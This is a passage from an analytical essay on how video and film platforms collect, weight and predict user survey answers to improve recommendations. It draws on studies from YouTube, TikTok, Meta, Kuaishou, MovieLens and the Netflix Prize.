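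This had a large effect on predictions. A standard model trained on volunteered ratings was wrong by 1.21 stars on average when it predicted ratings for the assigned songs. When the researchers gave a similar model the five probabilities in the last column, the average error fell to 0.71. In another version, they used these measured probabilities only as a starting guess and let the model learn the final values. That version still beat the standard model, but it did much worse than the one with fixed probabilities, apparently because it tended to treat almost every missing rating as two stars. Answers about randomly assigned songs provided information that the model could not reliably learn from volunteered ratings.

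A company that tests its model only on volunteered ratings may never notice the problem. The 2011 paper describes a hypothetical service whose users rate only what they would give five stars. A model trained on those ratings predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on held-out ratings from the same service, even if users would give one star to everything they left unrated. YouTube was once fairly close to this, with about 90% of its star ratings at the maximum.

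The experiment still had some selection because participants joined by clicking a link in the player. Even the ratings of assigned songs came from people willing to take part in a study.

### Weighting the answers at Google and TikTok

Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google applied the weighting method to survey answers. They sent surveys uniformly to all users and asked about an item sampled from each person's recent history, so respondents did not choose the items. They still found that response rates rose with satisfaction scores. They don't explain how they scored unanswered surveys, so the exact strength of this relationship is unclear.

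They built one neural network to predict both a user's answer and the chance that the user would respond. During training, they weighted each survey answer in inverse proportion to that chance. This can make the model unstable, because an answer from someone with a 0.1% chance of responding would count as much as 1,000 ordinary examples. They therefore kept the weights within limits set by the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates, which made training steadier but left some of the bias.

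In a live test, the new model reduced unsatisfying experiences overall compared with a version that ignored response rates. The improvement was largest among users who answered surveys least often, while those who answered most often had slightly more unsatisfying experiences. This is roughly what one would expect if the version that ignored response rates had favored frequent respondents over other users. Christakopoulou and colleagues don't define their measure of an unsatisfying experience. If it came from surveys, it would have some of the same bias.

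TikTok's version uses a "survey-submit model" to estimate whether a user will answer each type of survey. One of the model's most important inputs is the number of surveys the user has answered before. Yu and colleagues used weights based on these estimates to train a second model, which predicts complaints, for example that a video is sexually suggestive or does not belong on TikTok. The ranking formula can then move such videos down.

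They measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen complaint higher than a randomly chosen answer without a complaint. Guessing would give 0.5. Weighting raised accuracy from 0.742 to 0.766 for the satisfaction survey and from 0.753 to 0.781 for sexual content. In the quarter of cases least likely to get an answer, accuracy for the satisfaction survey rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

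In live tests, the share of survey answers that complained of sexual content fell by 1.44%, and the share that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. When Yu and colleagues applied the same weights to these results, so that reluctant respondents counted for more, the share complaining of sexual content fell by 3.9%, which suggests that those people benefited most. But if the survey-submit model is wrong about who stays silent, the error affects both the training and this measure of success.

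The accuracy figures have a similar limit, because Yu and colleagues could calculate them only for people who answered. Even among those people, weighting only partly corrected the predictions. Where an answer was least likely, the unweighted model predicted about a quarter as many complaints about sexual content as people made, and the weighted model predicted about half as many.

Some evidence from outside the surveys is also encouraging. After TikTok launched a system that combined the weighting with a method for predicting survey answers about videos that had none, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. It's hard to say how much of these declines came from the weighting. Reports and dislikes, like survey answers, also come only from users who choose to give them.

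### What random placement can and can't fix

Few people volunteer complaints. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) finds that, of 7,601 users of a video service, 60% reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw and over 95% reported fewer than one in 100. Cunningham and colleagues note that people on Facebook used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Organised groups can also report or block posts to stop others from seeing them, so some platforms limit how much reports and blocks count.

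Even when very few people answer, randomly placed surveys avoid several of these problems with star ratings and user controls. The platform decides which viewed item to ask about, so a user can't fill the data with opinions about one hated account, and a group that wants to bury a post can't count on being asked about it. Surveys can also reach people who would never look for a feedback button.

But random placement only determines who sees the question. If 98% of those people ignore it, the answers can be as skewed as in the example with satisfied and dissatisfied viewers. Platforms also place surveys less randomly than they could. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so that the answer reflects a real viewing experience. Someone who dislikes a longer video and swipes it away after two seconds never gets the question. These surveys also don't cover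 videos that the recommender didn't show.

The number of surveys someone has answered before helps predict who will respond, but is little help in predicting when. If a person answers mostly on good evenings, their few answers will make their feed look better than it is. A weight based on their history will do little to correct this, because it will be much the same on good and bad evenings. The person's behavior that evening might give some clue, but the logs often contain no sign of a bad mood.

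In the LaunchCast study, ratings from 400 people were enough to improve predictions for thousands of others. This suggests that a platform could use a small paid panel, whose members answered nearly every question, to find out which opinions its ordinary surveys miss, even if it never used their answers to personalise anyone's feed. The platform would still have to assume that people who agree to join a panel have roughly the same opinions as people who don't.

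## How much a handful of answers reveals about one person

A Kuaishou user who watches 200 videos a day volunteers about seven answers a year. Only part of each answer gives the platform information specific to that user, which it needs to improve that user's feed.

### What goes into a rating

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write person $i$'s rating of film $m$ as the sum of four parts:

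$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $q_m$ is the film's general appeal, $\mu_i$ is the person's habit of rating high or low, and $\tau_{im}$ is the match between this person and this film. $\varepsilon_{im}$ is noise from sources such as the viewer's mood and company that evening and the difficulty of turning an experience into a star rating.

Only the match between a person and an item helps a platform choose items for that person in particular. The platform can learn a film's general appeal from other people's answers, and a person's habit of rating high raises all their ratings equally, so it doesn't change which film comes first.

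For example, suppose a film's general appeal is 3.6 stars, and Ana and Ben both give it 3.5. Ana usually rates films 0.4 stars above average. This film suits her badly (−1.0), but she saw it with friends on a good evening (+0.5). Ben usually rates films 0.5 stars below average, and this one suits him fairly well (+0.4). The platform should therefore show more films like this one to Ben and fewer to Ana. If it has data on how they usually rate, it can calculate expected ratings of 4.0 for Ana and 3.1 for Ben, and so identify which of them the film suits. It still underestimates Ana's dislike by half because it can't separate the film's poor match from the effect of the good evening.

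The Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009, gives a rough idea of how large these parts are. Netflix released about 100 million star ratings and offered a million dollars for predictions 10% more accurate than its own. Bell and Koren (2007), in *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, measured how much simple averages reduce the typical error, and Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, report the winning score. Squaring these errors shows how much each step explains.

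| What the prediction uses | Typical error (stars) | Share of the original squared error removed |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all ratings | 1.130 | |
| Plus the film's general appeal | 1.053 | 13% |
| Plus the user's rating habit | 0.984 | 11% |
| Plus everything else the winners used | 0.857 | 18% |

The remaining 58% is noise, or matches between users and films that the winning team couldn't detect. (The winning score comes from a different sample of ratings, but Netflix designed the samples to be alike.) Users in the data had given an average of 209 ratings each, though many had given fewer than five. Feuerverger and colleagues thought that the winners had come close to the best possible accuracy for this data, partly because people don't always give the same film the same rating.

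### Asking the same person twice

When people rated the same items several times, only 35% always gave the same answer, according to *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017). About half used two different answers, and 15% used three or more.

Chen and colleagues looked at longer gaps between ratings on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by the GroupLens lab at the University of Minnesota. In 1,444 cases, a member had rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings correlated at 0.86 and were identical 49% of the time, on a scale from half a star to five stars in half-star steps.

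Some of these differences may come from changes in taste. But both ratings of a film can reflect the same viewing. If bad company spoiled that viewing, both ratings may be too low and still agree, so the correlation of 0.86 probably understates the noise.

A platform can reduce the noise by repeating questions. *Rate it again* (2009) found that asking users to re-rate items made predictions clearly more accurate. But on a panel that asks one question a day, every repeat replaces a question about something new.

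### How far a few answers should move an estimate

Suppose a platform wants to know how much one person likes cooking videos. If it relies only on that person's answers, a single bad evening can mislead it. If it relies only on the average user, it learns nothing about the person. The usual solution is to mix the two, giving the person's own average a weight $w$ and everyone's average the remaining $1-w$. Bell and Koren show that if both the noise and the differences between people follow a normal distribution, the best weight for $n$ answers is

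$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} / \sigma^2_{\text{people}}}.$$

In the ratio, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of the noise in one answer, and $\sigma^2_{\text{people}}$ is the variance between people in how much they really like cooking videos. The noise includes differences between cooking videos. Bell and Koren replaced the ratio with a constant and chose the value that gave the best predictions on ratings they had set aside.

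If people's liking for the topic had a standard deviation of half a star and the noise in each answer had a standard deviation of one star, the ratio of noise variance to liking variance would be 4.

| Answers about the topic | Weight on the person's own answers | Typical remaining error (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

If someone's only answer about cooking videos is one star above average, the platform should raise its estimate for that person by 0.2 stars. If they give 30 answers that average one star above, it should raise the estimate by 0.88 stars.

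But people have many interests. If a platform sorts its videos into 50 topics and the Kuaishou user's seven answers a year are each about a different one, those seven topics get a weight of 0.2 each and the platform learns nothing about the other 43. Someone who answered a question about one video every day would give 365 answers a year, or about seven per topic, for a weight of about 0.65. If half of those answers were about the person's five favorite topics, the weight would be about 0.90 for those five and 0.50 for the rest.

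The ratio of 4 is only an illustration. Chen and colleagues used a constant of 10 when estimating members' rating habits, which would give seven answers a weight of only about 0.4. But treating the 50 topics separately underestimates how much the answers reveal. If people who like cooking videos also tend to like gardening videos, a model can use an answer about one to predict interest in the other.

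In *Standing in Your Shoes* (2021), Lu, Ma and colleagues tested what people can infer about someone's taste from 15 answers. Sixteen participants each rated 15 films they had seen and explained each rating in a sentence. Other participants read these answers and estimated how much the person would like a set of films, most of them picked by recommenders. Three readers judged each person, and their estimates correlated with one another at only about 0.42. If the answers had made the person's taste clear, the readers should have agreed more, especially since they could also draw on the films' reputations. A model might get more out of the same answers. In earlier research that Chen and colleagues review, a recommender predicted MovieLens members' ratings better on average than other members did from the same profiles.

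### Forecasts from MovieLens members

The weighting formula uses answers to estimate a person's general taste, but an answer about a particular item may be more useful for that item. From March 2023 to May 2024, the MovieLens homepage asked members whether they had seen certain films. Those who said no could then predict their rating and say how sure they were. The question appeared 3.0 million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time.

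Members still made 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, and Chen and colleagues compared that rating with the forecast. They required the gap because most ratings that arrived sooner came within half an hour of the forecast, too soon for the member to have watched the film. Half of the ratings in the main sample came more than 58 days after the forecast.

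Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with three models that they trained on up to 33 million ratings, including everything the member had rated before making the forecast:

- Matrix factorization describes each member and each film with 64 numbers and predicts a high rating when the two sets fit together well.
- The neighborhood model uses the member's ratings of the 20 most similar films.
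- The combined model uses all the other predictions, along with facts such as the film's age and genre. It learned how to weigh them from other members' later ratings in the study.

| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Correlation after removing general appeal and rating habit | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's forecast | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 72% |
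| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighborhood model | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members predicted their own ratings better than any of the models did. Their lead was larger after Chen and colleagues removed the film's estimated general appeal and the member's rating habit, which left how well the film suited the member, plus noise. So members were doing more than recognising good films. They may have known, for example, that a trailer hadn't interested them, or that they loved a director whose films they had never rated.

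When Chen and colleagues added the forecast to the combined model, the squared error of its predictions for members it hadn't been trained on fell by 26%. When they started with the forecast and the member's stated certainty instead, adding all the models' information did not detectably improve the predictions.

Comparing members with MovieLens's own correlation of 0.34 makes the members look better than they should. Most of the 551 films were among the hundred that MovieLens ranked highest for the member in question, so its predictions were all quite similar and could hardly separate the films the member liked from the ones they didn't. The three trained models are a fairer comparison.

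### Who ended up in the sample

The 551 cases are only 2.1% of the forecasts, because members had to watch the film and then rate it. Members mostly watch films they expect to like. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to end in a rating. They limited this check to films with at least 195 earlier ratings, because members almost never went on to rate obscure ones. The forecasts' correlation was then 0.75, compared with 0.53 for matrix factorization and 0.54 for the neighborhood model. This correction has the same weakness as the weighting at Google and TikTok, and it doesn't account for the differences between MovieLens members, who are film enthusiasts, and the users of a video app.

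Members might also have repeated their forecast when they later rated the film. But in 238 cases, members said they hadn't seen a film that they had already rated at least a month earlier, and usually years earlier. Their forecasts still had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, which the forecasts couldn't have influenced.

### Where the models do as well

For those 238 films, the trained models did at least as well as the members, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.73. The films were older and more widely rated than those in the main sample, and the members had typically rated almost 2,000 films. With that much data, asking members gives the platform little advantage in accuracy.

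The trained models also came close to members at ranking one member's films, which matters most for a feed. Members ordered 72% of pairs correctly and the models 64% to 67%, but only 77 members had rated enough films for this test, and the gap could be due to chance. For ratings made at least 90 days after the forecast, the models did better than members, though only 27 members remained.

Members had their clearest advantage with films that few people had rated. In the third of the sample with the fewest earlier ratings, their forecasts correlated at 0.65 with the later rating, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorization. This suggests that a platform should ask about obscure or new items, but Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which individual questions would help. The quarter of films they picked as most promising, using a model, provided 36% of the total improvement, compared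 with 25% for a random quarter.

### What earlier answers add

A platform that could reuse old answers would need to ask far fewer questions. For example, someone who regularly expects to enjoy action films more than the models predict might also expect to enjoy the next one more. Chen and colleagues summarised each member's earlier forecasts, including how far they had differed from the models' predictions, and gave more weight to forecasts about films similar to the new one. The typical member in the sample had made 11 earlier forecasts.

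These summaries lowered the squared error of the combined model from 0.921 to 0.885, a change small enough to be due to chance. Adding the member's forecast for the film being predicted then lowered it to 0.702. So a person's answer about a film was very informative about that film, but their earlier answers about other films added little or nothing to the models' accuracy.

This is a problem for the paid panel, because a survey question about a video usually comes after the person has watched it, when the platform has already decided to show it. A panel member who watches 200 videos a day and answers one question a day gives an opinion on one video in 200. That answer can improve the rest of the feed only if it helps predict what the person will think of other videos. A platform also couldn't easily copy MovieLens and ask in advance. People can form an expectation of a film from its cast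 and story, but watching a 20-second video may take no longer than answering a question about it.

Earlier answers could still be useful despite the MovieLens result. The data are compatible with an improvement of up to about 10%, and Chen and colleagues tested only fairly simple summaries. More importantly, the models already had a median of 471 of the member's own ratings, which are also answers about other films. Those ratings clearly helped. For 172 of the 551 forecasts, the member had joined so recently that a model trained at the start of the month had none of their ratings, though they had typically entered about 100 by the time they made the forecast. When Chen and colleagues gave matrix factorization every rating up to that moment, its correlation across the whole sample rose from 0.42 to 0.54. A video platform that gets only seven answers a year from each person is much closer to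 having no ratings than to having hundreds, so the first hundred answers from a panel member could add far more than another 11 forecasts did on MovieLens.

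## Predicting the answers people did not give

Seven answers a year give little information about one person's taste, so platforms train their models on everyone's answers to predict the missing ones. Premise 4 is that these predictions don't fully make up for the missing answers.

### From a few answers to a prediction for every video

Each survey answer becomes one training example, paired with what the platform knew about the viewer and the video at the time. The platform usually reduces the answer to a 1 or a 0, such as satisfied or not. The model uses the information about the viewer and the video to estimate the probability that the answer is 1, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its probabilities closer to the recorded answers.

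Once trained, the model can predict answers for people who have never given any. Carla, for example, ignores surveys, but she watches home-repair videos to the end and skips pranks. If people with similar histories were satisfied with a new video about fixing taps, the model will predict that Carla would be too. The prediction will be wrong if Carla is a plumber and finds the advice too basic.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described an early version of this method at YouTube, a system that ranks videos by several objectives at once. Cunningham and colleagues note that these objectives included predicted survey answers. Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the recommender, gave a plainer account in a post on YouTube's blog, *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one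 to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings that everyone else would have given. YouTube's engineers keep some real ratings out of the training data to check the predictions against them.

The platform can then add the predicted answer to its ranking formula as another weighted term, as in the example with the bus routes. TikTok's model has a separate output for each possible answer, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that the video is sexually suggestive, and Yu and colleagues give each output its own weight. (Google has also used predicted answers as the reward in reinforcement learning.)

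### Meta's layer on top of existing predictions

Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It gets thousands of answers a day, far fewer than its records of behaviour, so in the design it described in January 2026, it trains only a small model on the answers. The main ranking model already predicts how each viewer will respond to each video, and the small model takes those predictions as input, along with some features that describe the video and the viewer's habits. It only has to learn how the existing predictions relate to people's answers. For example, it might learn that a video someone is likely to finish but unlikely to share usually gets a 4.

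Videos with a high predicted answer get a modest boost in the final ranking, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the predicted answers earlier, as training labels for the models that find candidates, so a wrong prediction can keep a video from reaching the final ranking.

Meta compared the new model with the rule of thumb it had used to guess people's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3% with the rule of thumb to 63.2% with the model. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the answers counted as a match.

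| Out of 100 rated videos | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted match, viewer agreed | 18 | 26 |
| Predicted match, viewer disagreed | 19 | 15 |
| Missed a real match | 21 | 13 |
| Correctly predicted no match | 42 | 46 |

The old rule was easy to beat, since always guessing "no match" would have been right slightly more often, 61% of the time. The rise in precision was also measured against this rule and not against the main ranking model, so it doesn't show how much the survey answers added to the behaviour predictions Meta already had.

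The live test is stronger evidence. Among more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. These ratings came from real viewers, so the model did more than fit old data. Meta also reports, without giving figures, that people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, which suggests that some of the improvement came from personalization.

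### Kuaishou's separate path for rare answers

When there is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, the answers may have little effect on a model trained on answers and behaviour together. Li and colleagues' EASQ system at Kuaishou addresses this by giving the answers their own small set of parameters.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W_0$. EASQ adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, $A$ and $B$, a technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation):

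$$h = W_0x, \qquad h_{\text{answers}} = BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 16,000, so a few answers can shift them noticeably. Two branches of the network then use the sum of $h$ and $h_{\text{answers}}$. Training the main branch on behaviour does not change $A$ and $B$, and training the satisfaction branch on answers does not change $W_0$.

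The satisfaction branch gives each video a score $\hat{s}$ and learns from pairs of videos. If video $i$ got a better answer than video $j$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} = -\log \sigma(\hat{s}_i - \hat{s}_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that $i$ beats $j$. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the satisfying video scores 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap because the feed uses the scores to put videos in order.

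As written, the formula doesn't require both answers to come from the same person. If they come from different people, the model can reduce the loss by learning who tends to be satisfied, which doesn't help it order anyone's feed.

A second loss carries the answers over to the main branch, whose score $\hat{y}$ decides the order of the feed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat{y}_i}{\hat{y}_j} - \log\frac{\hat{s}_i}{\hat{s}_j}\right]\right).$$

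The first fraction measures how strongly the main branch favours the satisfying video $i$, and the second measures the same for the satisfaction branch. The loss falls as the main branch's preference grows relative to the satisfaction branch's. The constant $\beta$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss changes. They adapted the formula from direct preference optimization, a way to train language models on people's choices between two outputs. That method compares the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself, whereas EASQ compares the main branch with the satisfaction branch, which keeps learning as new answers arrive. This loss updates only the main branch.

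Kuaishou then ranks videos by $\hat{y}$. The predicted answer influences the main score during training but, unlike at TikTok, is not a term in the ranking formula. Giving the second loss more weight improved results on past data up to a point, then made them worse.

Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the app, against the system Kuaishou was already using.

| Change compared with the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
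|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Forwarding videos | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

These improvements are small. If 70% of answers had been "Satisfied" before, for example, a relative increase of 0.93% would bring the share to about 70.7%. But the improvements appeared in real answers in both settings, and watch time didn't fall.

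In an earlier Kuaishou design, *SAQRec* (2024), Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained a separate satisfaction model, corrected it for selective response, and used it to estimate an answer for every interaction without one. The recommender then learned from these estimates as if people had given them. This provides plenty of training data but passes on the satisfaction model's mistakes. The recommender could gradually replace the estimates with its own, but when Zhang and colleagues delayed this too long, it relied too heavily on the satisfaction model's estimates and results got worse.

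The data came from 9,756 users who gave 62,026 answers in a week, an average of more than six each. About 1% of their interactions had an answer, roughly 100 times the share that Li and colleagues report for the whole platform. The offline test hid each user's latest click and checked whether the model could pick that video out from 99 others. It therefore measured how well the model predicted clicks, although survey answers are supposed to be a better signal than clicks. A seven-day live test raised watch time per user by 0.124% and the ratio of positive to negative feedback by 0.333%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the effect on survey answers.

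### How much of this is reweighted engagement?

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real ones, although it could sometimes do better. At that correlation, the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers. The Netflix Prize winners removed 42% of the squared error in star ratings, but they had far more ratings per person to learn from.

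The figure may not be typical of newer systems. The results for Reels imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the new model's yes-or-no predictions and viewers' answers, compared with 0.14 for the old rule. The two companies may have asked quite different questions, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

Even a weak prediction can improve a feed on average. Suppose predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.2, and the platform shows only the tenth of videos with the highest predictions. Those predictions are about 1.75 standard deviations above average, so the answers will be about

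$$0.2 \times 1.75 = 0.35$$

standard deviations above average. This is a sizeable improvement from a model that is usually far off about any single video. A real platform would gain less, because its feed is already selective and the predicted answer is only one influence on the ranking. So the low correlation doesn't contradict the live results at Meta and Kuaishou.

A harder question is where the improvement comes from. Suppose a predicted answer, $\hat{a}$, uses nothing but existing behaviour predictions $p_j$:

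$$\hat{a} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j a_j p_j\Big).$$

If the platform adds this to its ranking score with weight $v$, a small change in $p_j$ now affects the score as though the weight of action $j$ had changed from $w_j$ to

$$w_j + v\,\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})\,a_j.$$

Suppose comments have a weight of 5, as in the earlier example with the celebrity quarrel and the bus routes. If the model learns a coefficient of −8 for comments from the answers, then with $v = 1$ and a predicted answer near 0.5, the effective weight of a comment drops to $5 - 0.25 \times 8 = 3$. The platform could have got much the same result by lowering the weight on comments.

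Reweighting can still be valuable because survey answers, unlike logs, give the platform a reason to choose one weight over another. The right weight can also differ between people. Goodrow's example is a person who shares every video, including those they would rate one or two stars, so YouTube's system should give that person's shares little weight.

But if two videos have the same behaviour predictions, this simple model must predict the same answer for both. It can't distinguish a famine report that viewers close early but value from a dull video that they close early and forget. Meta's model has some information about the video itself, and TikTok's learns a description of each user and video, so both could in principle make such distinctions. But the models would have to learn these distinctions from answers, and answers about famine reports are probably rare.

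The more closely answers follow behaviour, the more of the missing answers a behaviour-based model can recover. Li and colleagues found that people's likes, viewing and other responses to a video were above their own average when they said they were satisfied with it, and below that average when they said they were dissatisfied. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the answers are valid. It also means that behaviour already contains some of the information in the answers.

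Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), found less overlap. They asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". Their measure of how much information two signals share was below 0.15 for every engagement signal they compared with the answers. That is a good reason to ask people, but it is a problem for prediction, since a model that mostly sees behaviour can't recover what behaviour doesn't contain. (Several signals together may say more than each does alone.)

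Real answers to this question helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. Accuracy rose from 78% to 83% among all users, and from 73% to 76% among those with little history on the platform. The chance of scoring a randomly chosen returner above a randomly chosen non-returner rose more for users with little history, from 0.63 to 0.70, than for all users, from 0.83 to 0.86. Some of this improvement may have little to do with the video, because people who already plan to open the app the next day will tend to say they are likely to return.

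Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and to the question about matching interests didn't significantly improve these forecasts, but Meta reports better retention after it started ranking Reels by predicted answers to the question about interests. Both results can hold because a person's opinion of one video may help little in predicting what that person does the next day, while a new ranking affects every video they see.

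To use their question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues also had to predict answers. They trained a simple model whose inputs included existing behaviour predictions, and left out neutral answers because these made it less accurate. Videos got a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, and a penalty that grew as the chance fell below 0.38. Videos in between were not adjusted, so only fairly confident predictions affected the ranking. In a 14-day test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, reported content fell by 1.36%, and sessions per user rose by 0.03%. But the benefit for people with little history came from their real answers, and Bakhshi and colleagues don't show that predicted answers help those people as much. In the SAQRec experiments, the improvement was larger for users with medium or high activity than for the least active.

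A platform can also improve survey answers without training on them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook model that predicted dislikes from light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using it in ranking increased answers that posts were "worth your time" by 3.3% and answers that they helped people understand political issues by 3.9%. It also reduced inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10%. So when real answers improve after a platform adds a survey model, the survey data may account for only part of the improvement. A better control group would get a feed ranked with the best possible use of engagement and negative feedback, but no survey data.

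### What an average can hide

The live tests show that using predicted answers can make users more satisfied on average, but not that the predictions are right for each person. Suppose 70% of viewers like only calm videos, the other 30% like only fast ones, and everyone's feed at first contains equal numbers of each. A model that learns only the overall shares predicts a 70% chance of satisfaction for every calm video and 30% for every fast one, whoever is watching. The platform therefore shows everyone calm videos.

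| Viewers | Satisfied with the mixed feed | Satisfied with the calm feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like calm videos (70%) | 50% | 100% |
| Like fast videos (30%) | 50% | 0% |
| **Everyone** | **50%** | **70%** |

A live test would show satisfaction up by 20 points, although nearly a third of viewers now get nothing they like. The model would also seem fairly accurate on past data. It would score 0.70 on the accuracy measure TikTok uses, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.77 for TikTok's best satisfaction model.

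Real models use much more information about each viewer than this one does, but it's unclear how much of their success comes from it. Yu and colleagues tested which inputs mattered most to TikTok's model by removing them one at a time. The top three were language, region and device, which each viewer shares with many others. The test can understate the importance of more personal inputs if other inputs carry similar information. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model worked better for some users, or for some kinds of content, than for others, differences that an average can also hide.

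Yu and colleagues wanted to check whether the model ordered videos correctly for each user, but almost nobody had answered questions about enough videos. They instead counted likes, shares and favourites as satisfied answers, and dislikes and reports as complaints. On this measure, the satisfaction model improved from 0.700 to 0.717. This partly defeats the purpose, because a model that had learned to recognise videos people like but later regret would score worse.

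Li and colleagues came closer to testing predictions for individual users. They ranked videos using real answers and averaged the results over users. EASQ put a satisfying video first 48% of the time in one setting and 51% in the other, compared with 47% and 48% for their version of SAQRec. But they didn't compare EASQ with a model that gives everyone the same prediction for a video, so some of its success could come from predicting which videos most people like.

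Premise 4 is therefore plausible but unproven. Predicted answers fix part of the problem, but nobody has published the comparison that would show how much of the personal part remains. A company could make that comparison by asking 1,000 people about 40 videos each and keeping their answers out of the training data. The videos should be a random sample of candidates, including some that the recommender would have ranked too low to show. Someone satisfied with 24 of the 40 would provide $24 \times 16 = 384$ pairs of one satisfying and one unsatisfying video. The company would count how many of those pairs the predicted answers rank correctly for that person.

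The company would then score the same pairs using each video's average predicted answer across all users, and again using the best formula based on engagement alone. If the personal predictions don't beat the averages, the model has learned which videos are generally satisfying but not whom they suit. If they beat the averages but not the engagement formula, the answers have added little to what the company could already predict from behaviour. The company should also check how many people do worse with the personal predictions than with the averages, since the overall result could hide them. Asking people about a few videos twice would help distinguish the model's mistakes from inconsistency in people's answers.

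Kuaishou could try a rough version of this test with people like the SAQRec users, who gave more than six answers in a week. But people who answer that often may be the easiest to predict, because the model has learned mostly from them. A proper test also needs people who normally ignore surveys, and few of them are likely to answer 40 questions for free.

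## Paying a panel of users for regular answers

Even people who volunteer for research seldom answer surveys for free. POPROX, a news research platform run by American universities, has emailed its subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press stories every day since January 2025. All have agreed to take part in studies. Many read only the headlines, so their clicks reveal little about what they thought. POPROX therefore sends subscribers a short weekly survey. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, report "very low engagement" with these surveys and are considering rewards for completing them.

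In a five-week study on the platform, Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026, *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*) sent seven surveys to 120 readers. They received 94 of a possible 840 responses (11%), all from 28 people. The other 92 readers answered none of the surveys, though some may have stopped reading, since 53 of the 120 never clicked on a story.

According to premise 5, payment would fix this. Payment does get more people to answer. *Digital Incentives in Surveys*, by Cortes, Holzman and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with parents in seven Texas school districts. Parents offered a reward started and finished surveys more often, and larger rewards worked better.

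Stray later led a project that paid people to report on their social media use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that about 77% of active participants answered a survey that offered $5 to $10 just before the election. Over the whole experiment, 53% of those who had kept the extension for at least a week answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys. Both figures are far above POPROX's 11%, but POPROX surveyed people every week and this project did so twice in several months, so money may explain only part of the gap.

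### What a panel adds

In a paid panel, a platform pays a group of its users to answer questions about their own feeds repeatedly over months or years. Hired raters, by contrast, judge results on behalf of other people. Google has used them for search results since 2005, according to MarTech's *Facebook's Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide*. A shop that gives a voucher for a review gets one opinion about one purchase. Proposals to pay everyone for their data mostly concern records that platforms already have, such as clicks, so they would change who profits from the data without adding any answers.

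Most obviously, a panel gets more answers from each person. Someone who answers once a day gives 365 answers a year, compared with about seven from the heavy Kuaishou viewer. A panel also lets a platform follow the same people over time, which is one reason the Partnership on AI post gives for paying them.

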